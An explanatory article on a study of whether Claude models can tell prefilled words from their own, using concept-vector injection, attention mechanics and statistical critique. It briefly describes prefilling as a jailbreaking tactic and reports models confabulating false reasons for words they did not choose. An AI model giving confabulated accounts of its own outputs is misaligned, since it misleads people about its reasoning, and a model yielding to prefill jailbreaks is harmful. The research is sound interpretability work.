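# Prefilled responses and injected concepts: how language models judge whether they meant what they said

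## Prefilled replies, stored activations and concept vectors

Prefilling means writing text into a language model's side of a conversation as if the model had written it. Developers do this mostly for practical reasons, but researchers also use it to study whether a model can tell what it meant to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) wrote unrelated words such as "bread" into the replies of Anthropic's Claude models, then asked the models whether they had meant to say them. The models usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added a pattern of numbers representing bread to the model's internal computations, at a point in the text before the reply, some models accepted the word as intended.

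One explanation for how a model judges whether it meant a reply is that its earlier computations contain information about what it was going to say, and it uses this stored intention when asked. Another is recomputation, in which the model uses the text to work out what it would have said and denies having meant a word that doesn't fit. Both are consistency checks, since both compare the reply with what came before it. Telling them apart requires knowing what a model computes at each point in a text and which of those results are still available when it answers.

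### Turns and tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so the reply grows one token at a time.

Anthropic trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns, according to *Create a Message*, a page of its developer documentation. The assistant is the character whose lines the model produces. The conversation is still a single sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each turn begins. In an older interface, which Anthropic has since deprecated, developers sent the whole conversation as one string, with a label before each speaker's words and the assistant's label at the end, and the model continued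 from there.

Nothing in such a sequence records who wrote the words in the assistant's turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the current interface as stateless. The developer normally sends the full history with every request, and earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude, although a beta feature can keep the conversation on Anthropic's servers for a few minutes. A prefilled "bread" arrives under the same label as a genuine one. The model can only go by how well the word fits with everything else, so if someone prefills exactly the word it would have picked, there is no difference to detect.

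### What prefills are for, and who still allows them

In the simplest use, a developer writes the start of a reply and the model continues it. Anthropic's guide uses the example of a multiple-choice question about the Latin name for ants. The developer starts the reply with "The answer is (" and limits the model to one token, and the model outputs the letter C. This is convenient for evaluations because a program can grade one letter more easily than a paragraph.

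Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists several other uses, including forcing a reply into a data format such as JSON, skipping introductory phrases, and resuming a reply that broke off. Developers also used prefills to avoid unnecessary refusals. In October 2025, Anthropic still recommended the technique, for example to keep a character consistent in role-play.

People also use prefills to get a model to do what its training is meant to prevent. If a reply already begins with a few compliant words, the model tends to continue in the same way. Lindsey describes this as a common jailbreaking tactic and says that developers train models to resist it, so Claude is reasonably good at noticing out-of-character words and changing course. A Claude model may therefore have learned to check its own side of the conversation before anyone asks whether it meant to say "bread".

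Starting with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic returns an error for any request that ends in a partial assistant message. Its stated reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. Earlier models still accept them. Developers can still place assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation, so they can send current Claude models a transcript like the one in the "bread" experiment, where a user's question follows the prefilled word.

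Other providers still support prefills in the last turn. As of November 2026, DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* includes a beta setting that forces an answer to begin with supplied text, and developers can also supply the model's preceding reasoning. Mistral AI documented a similar "prefix" setting in May 2026. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, documented one in June, and Huawei Cloud (2026) did so in August. The evidence for Alibaba's Qwen models is older. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* (2025) describes the feature as of February 2025.

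Provider policies matter less for models whose weights anyone can download, because whoever runs such a model controls both the whole token sequence and the model's internal computations. The second half of Lindsey's experiment needs access to those computations, since a chat interface doesn't let users edit activations.

### How a later token reads earlier results

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally at each token and layer. A layer is one stage of processing, and large models run dozens of them in a fixed order. For each token, the model keeps a vector, often thousands of numbers long, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector after layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers added. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into probabilities for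 the next token.

Part of each layer works on every token separately. The other part, attention, carries information from one token to another. At each layer the model computes three further vectors from a token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query describes what the token is looking for, the key what it has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on. Token *t* gives an earlier token *s* a weight that depends on how well the query of *t* matches the key of *s*:

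weight(t, s) ∝ exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the weights add up to 1. The model then uses these weights to average the values of the earlier tokens and adds the result to the residual stream of *t*. Real models run many such operations in parallel in each layer.

In models of this kind, the computation at each token can use only that token and the ones before it, so later tokens can't change the results. Software therefore stores the keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. If the software discards the cache and the model processes the text again from the beginning, the results are the same, apart from rounding.

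At the last token before a reply, the model computes probabilities for the reply's first word, even if a researcher has already filled that word in. The probabilities are the same as they would be if the model were about to write the reply itself. Something like a stored intention could therefore exist in a conversation where the model generated no text, though this doesn't show whether later tokens use it.

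Later tokens are also limited in what they can use, because attention at a given layer reads keys and values from that same layer at earlier tokens. If information about the coming word appears only in the late layers of one token, later tokens can read it only in their own late layers, with few layers left to process it.

In ordinary use, the text and the model's weights fully determine the cache. A model that retrieves a stored intention would therefore tend to give the same answer as one that recomputes the intention from the text, and questioning alone would not easily distinguish them. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a way to make the cache differ from what the text would produce.

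### Concept vectors and injection

Concept injection is such a way. It starts from the observation that many ideas correspond, at least approximately, to directions in activation space: when the idea is in play, the residual stream moves some distance along the direction. To find the direction, researchers compare activations from texts that involve the idea with activations from texts that do not. For the idea of text in capital letters, for instance, Lindsey recorded activations on a prompt in capitals and subtracted those on a control prompt. For single words Lindsey used a more uniform recipe, which in outline is:

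v(bread) = h(request to talk about bread) − average of h(requests to talk about other words)

Here *h* is the residual stream at one chosen layer, at the token just before the model's reply. The subtraction removes whatever all the requests have in common, such as the fact that they are requests, and leaves what is particular to bread. The model was about to talk about bread when Lindsey recorded its activations, so the vector may carry something like readiness to say the word as well as a representation of the topic. Lindsey notes that this makes it more plausible that the vector could pass for a plan to say the word.

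Injection adds the vector back in, somewhere it does not belong:

h' = h + αv

The experimenter chooses a layer and a set of tokens, replaces *h* with *h'* there, and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. The weights don't change, so the next conversation is unaffected unless the experimenter injects again.

At those tokens, the added vector can affect only the computations above the chosen layer, including the keys and values that later tokens attend to. Lindsey added each vector back at the layer it came from, and tried layers spaced roughly evenly through the model.

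The strength, α, is the multiplier. At α = 1 the experimenter adds exactly the difference recorded for bread, and at α = 2 twice that. In a related experiment, Lindsey asked models directly whether they noticed an injected thought, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. At low strengths the models typically reported nothing. At high strengths they talked about the concept instead of answering the question, as when an injection of "dust" produced "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", and at still higher strengths they often produced garbled text. The vector's direction also mattered, since random vectors as long as a concept vector at strength 8 led Claude Opus 4.1 to report an injected thought in only 9 of 100 trials.

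Injection adds to *h* rather than replacing it, so the original content can survive. Lindsey injected unrelated words over the tokens of a sentence. At moderate strengths and in a suitable range of layers, Opus 4.1 could name the injected word when asked what it was thinking about, and could still copy out the sentence exactly. In a prefill experiment, an injection that wiped out the preceding sentence would make any later judgement about the reply hard to interpret.

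### What "retroactive" means

Lindsey describes the injection as retroactive, which can confuse readers who know how chat systems work. If each request sends the conversation as plain text and the model processes it from scratch, a change to the activations during an earlier turn should be lost by the next turn and have no effect on later answers.

The experimenter first puts together the complete transcript, including the prefilled word and the question about it, and then has the model process it. When processing reaches the chosen tokens before the prefilled word, the experimenter adds the vector. If the experimenter had added it during a previous run and passed on only the text, the injection could not affect the model's answer. The injection is called "retroactive" because those tokens come before the reply in the transcript, even though the vector is added after the reply was written.

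With a key-value cache, the experimenter needs to make the alteration only once for each chosen token, when the model first processes it, because the altered keys and values stay in the cache. Without a cache, the experimenter has to repeat the alteration each time the model reprocesses the text to produce another token, but the effect is the same.

Suppose a user writes "The clock stopped" and asks for one word, the researcher prefills "bread" as the reply, and the user then asks whether the model meant to say it. The table shows the position of each part of this toy transcript, treating each word as one token and leaving out punctuation.

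| Position | Token | Injection | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | h + αv | The bread vector joins the word's own activations |
| 2 | clock | h + αv | As at position 1 |
| 3 | stopped | h + αv | As at position 1 |
| 4 | One | none | Attention can read altered results from 1–3 |
| 5 | word | none | As at position 4 |
| 6 | marker that opens the model's turn | none | The model computes probabilities for the reply's first word |
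| 7 | bread | none | The researcher's word takes the place of the model's choice |
| 8 | marker that opens the user's turn | none | The reply is over |
| 9 | Intended | none | The model processes the question |
| 10 | marker that opens the model's turn | none | The model computes the first word of its answer |

Without the injection, position 6 might give a high probability to "time" and almost none to "bread". With it, the higher layers at positions 1 to 3 carry a bread component. Positions 4 to 6 can use this information, and the probabilities at position 6 may shift towards "bread". The shift doesn't change the word at position 7, which is fixed in advance. But position 10 can use information from all the positions before it, and the answer that begins there may change from disowning the word to accepting it. The tokens at positions 1 to 10 are the same in both runs.

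A change in the answer would therefore show that it depends on activations from before the reply, but not that the model had used a stored intention. Position 10 can access the sentence about the clock only through keys and values at earlier positions, so a model that recomputes what it would have said must also use earlier activations. Lindsey acknowledges this and describes a spectrum from the raw input to a late-layer representation of the intended word. The injection would not affect recomputation that drew only on layers below it. It would affect recomputation that drew on higher layers, and could make the model accept "bread" without any record of a plan to say it.

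## The prefilled-word experiment on Claude models

The real experiment is close to the toy transcript about the clock. In each trial, Lindsey gave a Claude model the instruction "Tell me what word you think about when you read the line below", told it to answer immediately, and gave it a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." Instead of letting the model answer, Lindsey filled in a randomly chosen word as its reply and added a second user message asking, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model wrote only the answer to that question.

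The instruction comes before the sentence here, so only the formatting that opens the assistant's turn separates the sentence from the prefilled word.

The model is asked whether it meant to say the word or said it by accident. Someone else wrote the word, so neither answer is exactly right, but "accident" is closer, and Lindsey treats it as correct. The question doesn't mention prefilling or injection. When Lindsey asked models directly about injected thoughts, he told them beforehand that a researcher could inject them. He used the prefill test to find out whether models would refer to their earlier activations without being told that anything unusual might be going on.

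Lindsey made 50 random pairs from a list of 50 sentences and a list of 50 words. The sentences describe everyday scenes, such as a cat on a windowsill or a leaky faucet. The words are all nouns, ranging from "milk" and "denim" to "secrecy" and "amphitheaters". Some possible pairs would not be odd, since one of the sentences is "Fresh bread was baking in the oven". But only about five of the 2,500 combinations pair a word with a sentence that already contains it, and a random draw of 50 pairs would include one of these roughly a tenth of the time. Nearly every prefilled word therefore had little or nothing to do with its sentence.

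### Making and adding the vectors

Lindsey made the vectors by the subtraction described earlier. The request was "Tell me about {word}.", with the word in lowercase, and Lindsey recorded the activations at the colon after the label "Assistant". Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for a list of 100 other words, which includes "gondolas", "vinegar" and "patience" but none of the 50 test words. ("Butterflies" is on the list twice, which makes little difference to the average.)

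In each trial, Lindsey added the vector to every token of the sentence and no other tokens, at a strength of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. The injection ended before the prefilled word, whereas in the test that asked models to report injected thoughts, it continued while the model wrote its reply.

The vector also ends up in the middle of a user's sentence, where the model isn't about to say anything. This situation never occurs in training, and Lindsey lists the artificiality of injection among the study's limitations.

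### The "bread" transcript

Lindsey gives two example conversations with Claude Opus 4.1, both generated at temperature 0, so the software always picked the most probable token. In the first, the prefilled word is "bread", and without an injection Opus 4.1 calls it an accident. The Decoder's article *According to Anthropic, language models can perceive some of their own internal states* describes the model as usually apologising and correcting itself.

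When asked the same question with the bread vector added to the sentence, Opus 4.1 instead accepts the word as intended and gives a reason why bread came to mind. The reason is bizarre, and the model then recognises this and backs away from it. In the second example, the reason is more plausible and the model states it confidently.

Both reasons are false, because Lindsey chose the words at random. Lindsey calls the explanations confabulations, a term from psychology for made-up accounts that the speaker doesn't recognise as made up.

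The model claims to have meant "bread" before it writes any reason for the claim. By the time it withdraws the claim, the reason is in the text, and the model can assess it like any other writing. A commenter on a LessWrong post about Lindsey's study suggested a mundane explanation that fits this sequence. The injection might make the model less certain that the original text was unrelated to bread, until it tries to reason through the connection. The model would then have accepted the word by misjudging the sentence, without any memory of a plan.

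The acceptance may also be less mistaken than it looks. Lindsey took the first half of the transcript from an earlier experiment in which models answered freely and often named the injected word when asked what word they were thinking about. With the bread vector injected, Opus 4.1 might well have said "bread" if it had answered freely. If so, it was roughly right about what it would have said, even though it was wrong about who wrote the word.

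### Scoring the answers

To measure how often this happens, Lindsey ran the 50 pairs at temperature 1, where the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and cut off each answer after 20 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models in the study, then judged whether the assistant had claimed in each answer that it intended to say the word. The apology rate is the share of trials in which the assistant did not make that claim.

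The judging prompt included the prefilled word but not the sentence, so Sonnet 4 couldn't consider how well the word fit the sentence and had to judge by the wording of the answer alone. This was a sensible precaution, but Lindsey doesn't report comparing Sonnet 4's verdicts with those of human graders.

An answer that claims intent and then withdraws the claim, as in the "bread" example, counts as an acceptance. Twenty tokens are only about 15 English words, so the text Sonnet 4 received would often have ended before any withdrawal. Lindsey justifies the short limit by saying that the first few tokens usually show which way an answer will go. This is reasonable if the goal is to record the model's first verdict. But the drop in apologies then includes an unknown number of cases in which the model would have reversed its answer a sentence later, and scoring complete answers by their final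 position might give a smaller effect.

Some answers neither accept nor disown the word. A model might say that it doesn't have intentions, or produce garbled text at strength 16. Sonnet 4 graded each answer yes or no on whether the assistant claimed intent, and the natural grade for answers like these is no, which is counted as an apology. For these answers, the scoring works against the drop in apologies that Lindsey was looking for, because an injection strong enough to garble the answer would raise the apology rate.

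A more serious gap is that Lindsey doesn't report how often models disown words they did choose. Asking whether something was an accident suggests that it may have been, and a model that tends to accept such suggestions would apologise for its own words too. A high apology rate for random prefills is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell them from its own replies. The comparison between trials with and without an injection doesn't have this problem, because the question is the same in both.

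### The controls

Lindsey compared several conditions, plotted the results as curves and described them in words. Neither the October 2025 article nor the 2026 version gives the apology rates as percentages in its text.

| Condition | Vector | Tokens that receive it | Result for Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | none | none | Usually disowns the word |
| Matching concept | the prefilled word's | the sentence | Disowns the word less often, within a range of layers |
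| Random concept | another word's | the sentence | Disowns the word more often than with the matching concept |
| Matching concept, after the reply | the prefilled word's | the question about the reply | No similar drop in apologies |

The random-concept condition controls for the possibility that injecting any concept would make a model accept the prefilled word as intended. A large change to the activations might make the model less sure of itself, or more likely to answer yes to any question. If so, injecting "trumpets" should make it accept "bread" about as readily as injecting "bread" does. The random vectors came from the same set of 50 as the matching ones, so they were no weaker on average. The difference in results must therefore come from the match between the injected concept and the prefilled word.

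A separate check from the injected-thoughts test supports the same conclusion, though only indirectly, because the injection was in a different place. Lindsey injected concept vectors while asking Opus 4.1 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether most spiders have six legs, and the model didn't answer yes more often.

In the next condition, Lindsey moved the matching vector to the user's question about whether the word was an accident. The question has 11 words and the sentences have between six and nine, so the amount injected was similar, and it was closer to the answer than before. If the model accepted "bread" just because something bread-related was active when it answered, this injection should have been at least as effective at getting the model to accept the word. It wasn't, and Lindsey concludes that the concept has to be present before the prefilled word for the model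 to accept the word as intended.

Of the controls, this one bears most directly on whether models use a stored intention, but it doesn't settle the matter. A model that consulted a record of what it was going to say would ignore "bread" in the later question, because the reply was already over. A model that only checked whether the reply fits the sentence would ignore it too, because the user asked for a word prompted by the sentence and the later question doesn't affect that fit.

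Lindsey also checked whether the injection had overwritten the sentence. In separate runs with the same vectors on the same tokens, Lindsey asked the model to repeat the sentence and counted a trial as a success only if the whole sentence appeared in the output. Opus 4.1 could do this at moderate injection strengths in a suitable range of layers.

Copying a sentence is a weak test of whether the model still understands it, because copying requires only the words and their order. Lindsey suggests that models may retrieve these through attention in early layers. An injection halfway up the model would not affect those layers, so Opus 4.1 could copy the line about the clock perfectly while its higher layers connected it with bread. The transcription results rule out crude damage to the sentence, but not a change in what the model takes it to be about.

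### The most effective layer

The injection reduced apologies only within a certain range of layers. For Opus 4.1, the effect was greatest just past the middle of the model. In the two other tests with injected concepts (reporting an injected thought, and naming one while copying a sentence), the best layer was about two thirds of the way through. Injecting at that layer was not effective in the prefill test.

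Lindsey takes this as a sign that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of self-report. Comparisons between layers need some caution, because changing the layer changes both the vector and where it is injected. A poor result could mean only that the vector from that layer represents the word badly. That can't explain the result two thirds of the way through the model, though, because the vectors from that layer worked well in the other tests.

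The naming test is the most informative comparison because it uses the same instruction and sentences, and the vector is also added to the sentence tokens. When Opus 4.1 was free to reply, it answered with the injected word or a related one most often when the injection was at the layer two-thirds of the way through the model. But injecting at that layer did little to make it accept the word when Lindsey had prefilled it.

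The simplest version of the stored-intention account does not easily explain this. If the model looked up the word it had been about to say, an injection that changed that word should also change its verdict on the prefill. The limit on attention described earlier may be the reason it doesn't. An intention that forms only in the upper layers may be enough to produce the next word, but reach later tokens too late to help answer a question. Another possibility is that the verdict depends on what the sentence seems to be about, which the model may represent at a lower layer than its choice of word.

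The comparison is somewhat loose. The location of each peak is approximate, because Lindsey didn't test every layer. In the naming test, Sonnet 4 scored the answers by choosing the most closely related word from a list of ten, so "toast" could count as a success for "bread". The injection strength that worked best may also have differed between the two tests.

### Comparing Claude models

The study covered nine publicly available Claude models, from Haiku 3, Sonnet 3 and Opus 3 to Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Lindsey ran the experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't include that model or any later ones.

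To summarise each model in one number, Lindsey took the largest reduction in apologies at any layer and strength. The starting point was either the rate without an injection or the rate with a random concept, whichever was lower:

reduction = max over *l*, α of [min(A_none, A_random) − A_match]

*A* is the apology rate in each condition, *l* is the layer and α is the strength. Taking the lower of the two baselines is strict, because a reduction counts only if the matching concept reduces apologies more than a random one does. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had the largest reductions, and many of the other models had smaller but positive ones.

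The size of the reduction depends partly on how often a model disowns prefilled words without the injection. A model that disowns 95% of them can show a reduction of up to 95 points, while one that disowns 30% can show at most 30, even if the injection leads it to accept every word. The ranking therefore reflects both how much the injection affects a model and how readily the model apologises without it, and the second may depend a lot on the manner that developers train into it.

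Chance is a bigger problem for the smaller effects. With *n* trials and a true apology rate of *p*, the standard error of the measured rate is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 trials, the standard error is about 7 percentage points when *p* is 50% and about 4 points when *p* is 90%. A reduction is the difference between two such rates, so if the two sets of trials are independent, its standard error is about 10 points when both rates are near 50% and 6 points when both are near 90%. Reusing the same 50 pairs in both conditions would lower it somewhat, because some variation between pairs would cancel out.

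Choosing the best result from a large set makes this worse. Suppose that Lindsey had tested ten layers at five strengths each, for 50 combinations, and that the injection had no effect on a particular model. Some combinations would still fall below the baseline by luck, and the summary number would be the largest of these chance reductions. Even with the stricter baseline, it would average around 10 points if the true apology rate were 90%, and around 15 points if it were 50%. Noise alone would therefore almost always produce a small positive number in this comparison.

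The result for Opus 4.1 is harder to put down to chance. Its apologies became less frequent with injection at a range of layers, whereas a lucky combination of layer and strength would tend to be isolated. Lindsey also tried injecting the vector after the reply and found no similar effect, although there was just as much opportunity for a lucky result. For the weaker models, a convincing test would involve choosing the layer and strength using one set of sentence and word pairs, then measuring the reduction on a new set. Lindsey doesn't report having done this.

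An improvement requiring less computation would be to compare the model's probabilities for the opening words of each answer instead of sampling a single answer. A drop in the chance of apologising from 95% to 70% would then be visible in every trial. With one sampled answer per pair, it shows up only as a few more acceptances out of 50.

Even if the ranking is right, the reason for it is unclear. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the study, and Lindsey suggests that this kind of ability may grow with general capability. But Claude models differ in other ways too, including how Anthropic trained them to behave after they had learned to predict text. That later training strongly influenced the study's other tests, where some older models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises and versions trained to avoid refusals did better. Lindsey acknowledges that the models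 aren't a well-controlled set and that it is hard to say why they differ.

All of the prefill results also come from a single wording of the conversation. Lindsey notes that results probably depend on the prompt, perhaps heavily. When Lindsey removed "Answer immediately" from the naming test, the Opus models performed substantially worse, and the prefill transcript contains the same phrase.

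## Why injecting the concept changes the model's answer

Adding the bread vector to a sentence about a clock makes Opus 4.1 more likely to say that it meant "bread". There are at least four ways this could happen:

- The model compares the word with a stored intention, which the injection has changed.
- The model recomputes what it would have said, using a reading of the sentence that the injection has altered.
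- The sentence now seems related to bread, so "bread" looks like a sensible answer.
- The injection makes the model more likely to say yes, whatever the question.

Lindsey discusses stored intentions and recomputation, and ran controls for a bias towards answering yes, but doesn't say what each explanation predicts for each control. The table's predictions are inferences from how each mechanism would have to work.

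| Test on Opus 4.1 | Result | Stored intention | Recomputation | Apparent fit | Bias towards yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | Usually disowns the word | Disowns | Disowns | Disowns | No prediction |
| Matching concept in the sentence | Accepts more often | Accepts more | Accepts more | Accepts more | Accepts more |
| Random concept in the sentence | Disowns more often than with the matching concept | As found | As found | As found | Accepts as often as with the matching concept |
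| Matching concept in the later question | No similar drop in apologies | As found | Probably as found | As found | Similar drop |
| Copying out the sentence | Can be exact | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Matching concept at the best layer for naming | Not effective | Accepts more | Accepts more | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| Unrelated yes-or-no questions | No more yes answers | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | More yes answers, perhaps too few to notice |

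### The case for each explanation

The model already computes probabilities for the first word of its reply, and looking up that result later should take less work than recomputing it. Lindsey also suggests that training might favour a stored intention because it would help a model catch prefilled jailbreaks. Injecting the concept could change the prediction that the model later looks up. A random concept would change it to the wrong word, and a bread vector injected in the later question would come too late to change it. The results of both controls fit this explanation. The layer results fit less well, because the injections that most changed what Opus 4.1 said had little effect on what it accepted as intended.

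Recomputation doesn't require the model to keep any record of a plan. When the question comes, the model attends to the instruction and the sentence again and works out an answer in the usual way. The sentence still carries the bread vector, so the answer is again "bread". Recomputation makes a less certain prediction when the vector is in the question, because the model would be recomputing at or just after those tokens and the vector could affect the result. The absence of a similar drop in apologies is therefore only slight evidence against recomputation. The layer results are stronger evidence, because an injection that makes the model say "bread" when it answers freely should have the same influence when it works out its answer a second time.

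The transcription control isn't evidence against the idea that injection changes how the model reads the text, because Opus 4.1 could copy the sentence perfectly under the same injections that changed the word it thought of.

The model may not need to work out which word it would have said. A person can tell that "bread" is an odd response to a ticking clock without deciding what they would have said instead. If the injection adds a bread component to the model's representation of the sentence, "bread" stops seeming odd. Adding a trumpets component wouldn't have this effect, and neither would injecting bread into the later question, because the word has to fit the sentence. This explanation is also consistent with the layer results, since a model could represent what a sentence is about at one layer and choose a word at a higher one. None of Lindsey's controls counts against it, and it assumes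 less than explanations that rely on a stored intention or recomputation.

### Could it just be a bias towards yes?

The best evidence for a general bias comes from experiments that ask models whether they notice an injected thought. *Introspection or entropy?*, an online post about tests on 14 open-weight models, reports that injection tends to push a model's scores for "yes" and "no" closer together. Answers that would have been a confident "no" shift towards "yes", and many that would have been a confident "yes" shift towards "no". In all 14 models, it made no significant difference whether the injected concept was the one the question asked about. If Opus 4.1 is normally confident that a prefilled word was an accident, a loss of confidence alone could make it accept more such words as intended.

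The post also explains why Lindsey's check on unrelated yes-or-no questions is weaker than it looks. As an invented example, suppose an injection raises the score for yes by 4 points relative to the score for no. If yes starts 10 points behind, as it might for "Is the Earth flat?", its probability rises from about 0.005% to 0.25%, and someone counting answers would see no change. If yes starts 3 points behind, the same shift raises its probability from 5% to 73%.

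The random-concept control doesn't have this weakness, because the question and the starting scores are the same in both conditions. The random concept produced fewer acceptances than the matching one, and the matching vector had no similar effect on the later question, so a bias towards yes can't be the whole explanation. It may still contribute to the size of the effect.

The random-concept control might not rule out a narrower bias. A commenter on the LessWrong post *tests of llm introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* suggested that injecting a concept might add an intention to talk about it soon. After an injection of "bread", a model might then accept the word because explaining why it came to mind is a way to talk about bread. An injection of "trumpets" would give the model no such reason to accept "bread".

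Lindsey tested this idea in the injected-thoughts experiment by telling Opus 4.1 to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the concept whether or not it reported an injection, but it still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials, close to the 20% with the original prompt. For the prefilled word, the more relevant test is the injection into the later question. That injection should have made Opus 4.1 at least as inclined to talk about bread, but it didn't reduce apologies in the same way.

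### Concordance heads

Lindsey suggests that the model uses attention heads, the parallel attention operations in each layer, to compare the word with an intention. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes or no when asked whether a banana is yellow. They expected it to work out the colour of a banana and compare this with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did.

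Some attention heads responded directly to whether the colour word and "banana" went together. At the colour word, the query carried information about yellow or red, and at "banana" the key carried information about bananas. Concordance heads, as the researchers call them, attended more strongly to "banana" when the colour was right, and discordance heads did so when it was wrong. Adding some red to the query and removing some yellow flipped the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that the model had first worked out the total.

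In Lindsey's version, the query represents the word in the reply and the key represents the word the model intended to say. Lindsey offers this as a natural candidate, without identifying the heads involved in Opus 4.1. The effect of an injection on such a head is easy to calculate if the key is simply a copy of the earlier state *h*:

new score = q · (h + αv) / √d = q · h / √d + α(q · v) / √d

The injection adds the last term, which is large when the query for the prefilled word points in the same direction as the injected vector.

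In an invented model, each state has four numbers, for clocks, bread, trumpets and loudness. The clock sentence has the state (3, 0, 0, 2). The prefilled word "bread" produces the query (0, 4, 0, 0), and "time" produces (4, 0, 0, 0). The bread vector is (0, 1, 0, 0), the trumpets vector is (0, 0, 1, 0), and α is 2. Since *d* is 4, each product is divided by 2. The head can attend either to the sentence or to a neutral token whose score is always 2.

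| Prefilled word | Injection | State of the sentence | Match score | Attention to the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| time | none | (3, 0, 0, 2) | 6 | 98% |
| bread | none | (3, 0, 0, 2) | 0 | 12% |
| bread | bread | (3, 2, 0, 2) | 4 | 88% |
| bread | trumpets | (3, 0, 2, 2) | 0 | 12% |

The bread injection raises the match score by 4, so the head now treats "bread" almost as it treats "time". The trumpets injection is just as strong but makes no difference, as in Lindsey's random-concept control. In a real model the score wouldn't rise so neatly, because the model transforms and rescales the state before using it as a key, and there may be several layers between the injection and the head.

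The calculation is the same whatever the key represents. The 3 in the first position could represent the model's plan to say "time" or only the sentence's topic, clocks. In the banana example, the key carried information about the banana rather than about the answer, yellow. If a head worked the same way on a prefill, it would compare "bread" with the sentence, not with an intended reply. The evidence from Kamath and colleagues is therefore more consistent with a check of apparent fit than with a check of stored intention, which Lindsey uses the evidence to explain.

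Injected vectors can affect attention through the keys. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten tokens and asked small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to identify the token or answer "none". They identified attention heads that influence whether a model reports a change, and split the change in these heads' attention scores into a part from altered keys and a part from altered queries. Removing the part from the keys reduced accuracy more than removing the part from the queries.

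The models located some concepts more easily than others. In the heads that Zou and colleagues studied, the main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the easier concepts as for the harder ones, but the queries aligned with it better. Together with other differences, this made the change in score at the relevant token 1.76 to 5.31 times as large. In the invented example, the vector's direction would matter more than its length. However, the models in this study had to locate an alteration, and Opus 4.1 may not use similar heads to judge a prefilled word.

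### Reading an injection from an earlier turn

A consistency check can explain the changed answer only if information about the injected concept lasts until the user asks about the reply. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether this information lasts in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. They injected a concept while the model processed the first user message and a fixed reply, and kept the resulting key-value cache. They then stopped injecting and asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. The text was identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from the cache.

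When the prompt gave a plain description of the set-up, the injection raised the probability of yes only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how earlier activations can reach later tokens and included the abstract of Lindsey's study, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The injection changed the probability by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so some of the effect may be a general loss of confidence. However, random vectors of the same length raised the probability of yes by an average of only 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors.

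Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to identify the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, in shuffled order. They read its answer from a layer near the top, because the signal weakened in the last few layers. With the best prompt, the answers carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. The model almost always identified "programming" and never identified "cats" or "bread". A simple tendency to say the injected word can't explain the successes, because the model had to find the right number and the injection had already stopped.

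The most relevant finding for the prefill experiment is that the content of an injection can survive in the cache and influence a later turn, even if the model doesn't notice anything wrong. The list answers carried the most information under a prompt where the model was no better than chance at saying whether an injection had happened. A model that accepts "bread" could likewise have information about bread available from the sentence but no sign that it came from outside. This is an inference from a different task, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected into the assistant's reply as well as the user's message, whereas Lindsey injected only into the sentence. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the model can report on an injected representation that persists, not that it monitors its own states.

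### Topic and plan in the same vector

The information that persists could be a topic, a plan or both, because Lindsey recorded the bread vector when the model was about to answer a request to talk about bread. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues made their vectors from similar requests, so their results have the same ambiguity.

If the model's answer depends on a plan, the injection puts something like an intention into the cache, where a model that consults stored intentions could find it. But that intention would be in an odd place, on the tokens of the user's sentence, and the model would have to treat it as its own anyway. If the answer depends on the topic, the injection makes the user's sentence seem to be about bread, and the model needs no intention to accept the word.

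An experimenter could try to separate the topic from the plan to say the word by making a vector for each. The topic vector could come from activations recorded when the model has read a text about bread but is about to describe rivers. The plan vector could come from activations recorded just before the model answers a riddle whose answer is "bread", with the word itself absent from the prompt. The plan vector would probably still contain some of the topic, since planning to say a word may involve representing what it means. But if it produced far more acceptances than the topic vector at the same strength, that would support a stored intention or recomputation over apparent fit.

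### Naming the word and accepting it

If accepting "bread" is an accurate report about the altered model, the injections that make the model say the word should also make it accept the word. But injections at the layer that works best for naming don't make the model accept it.

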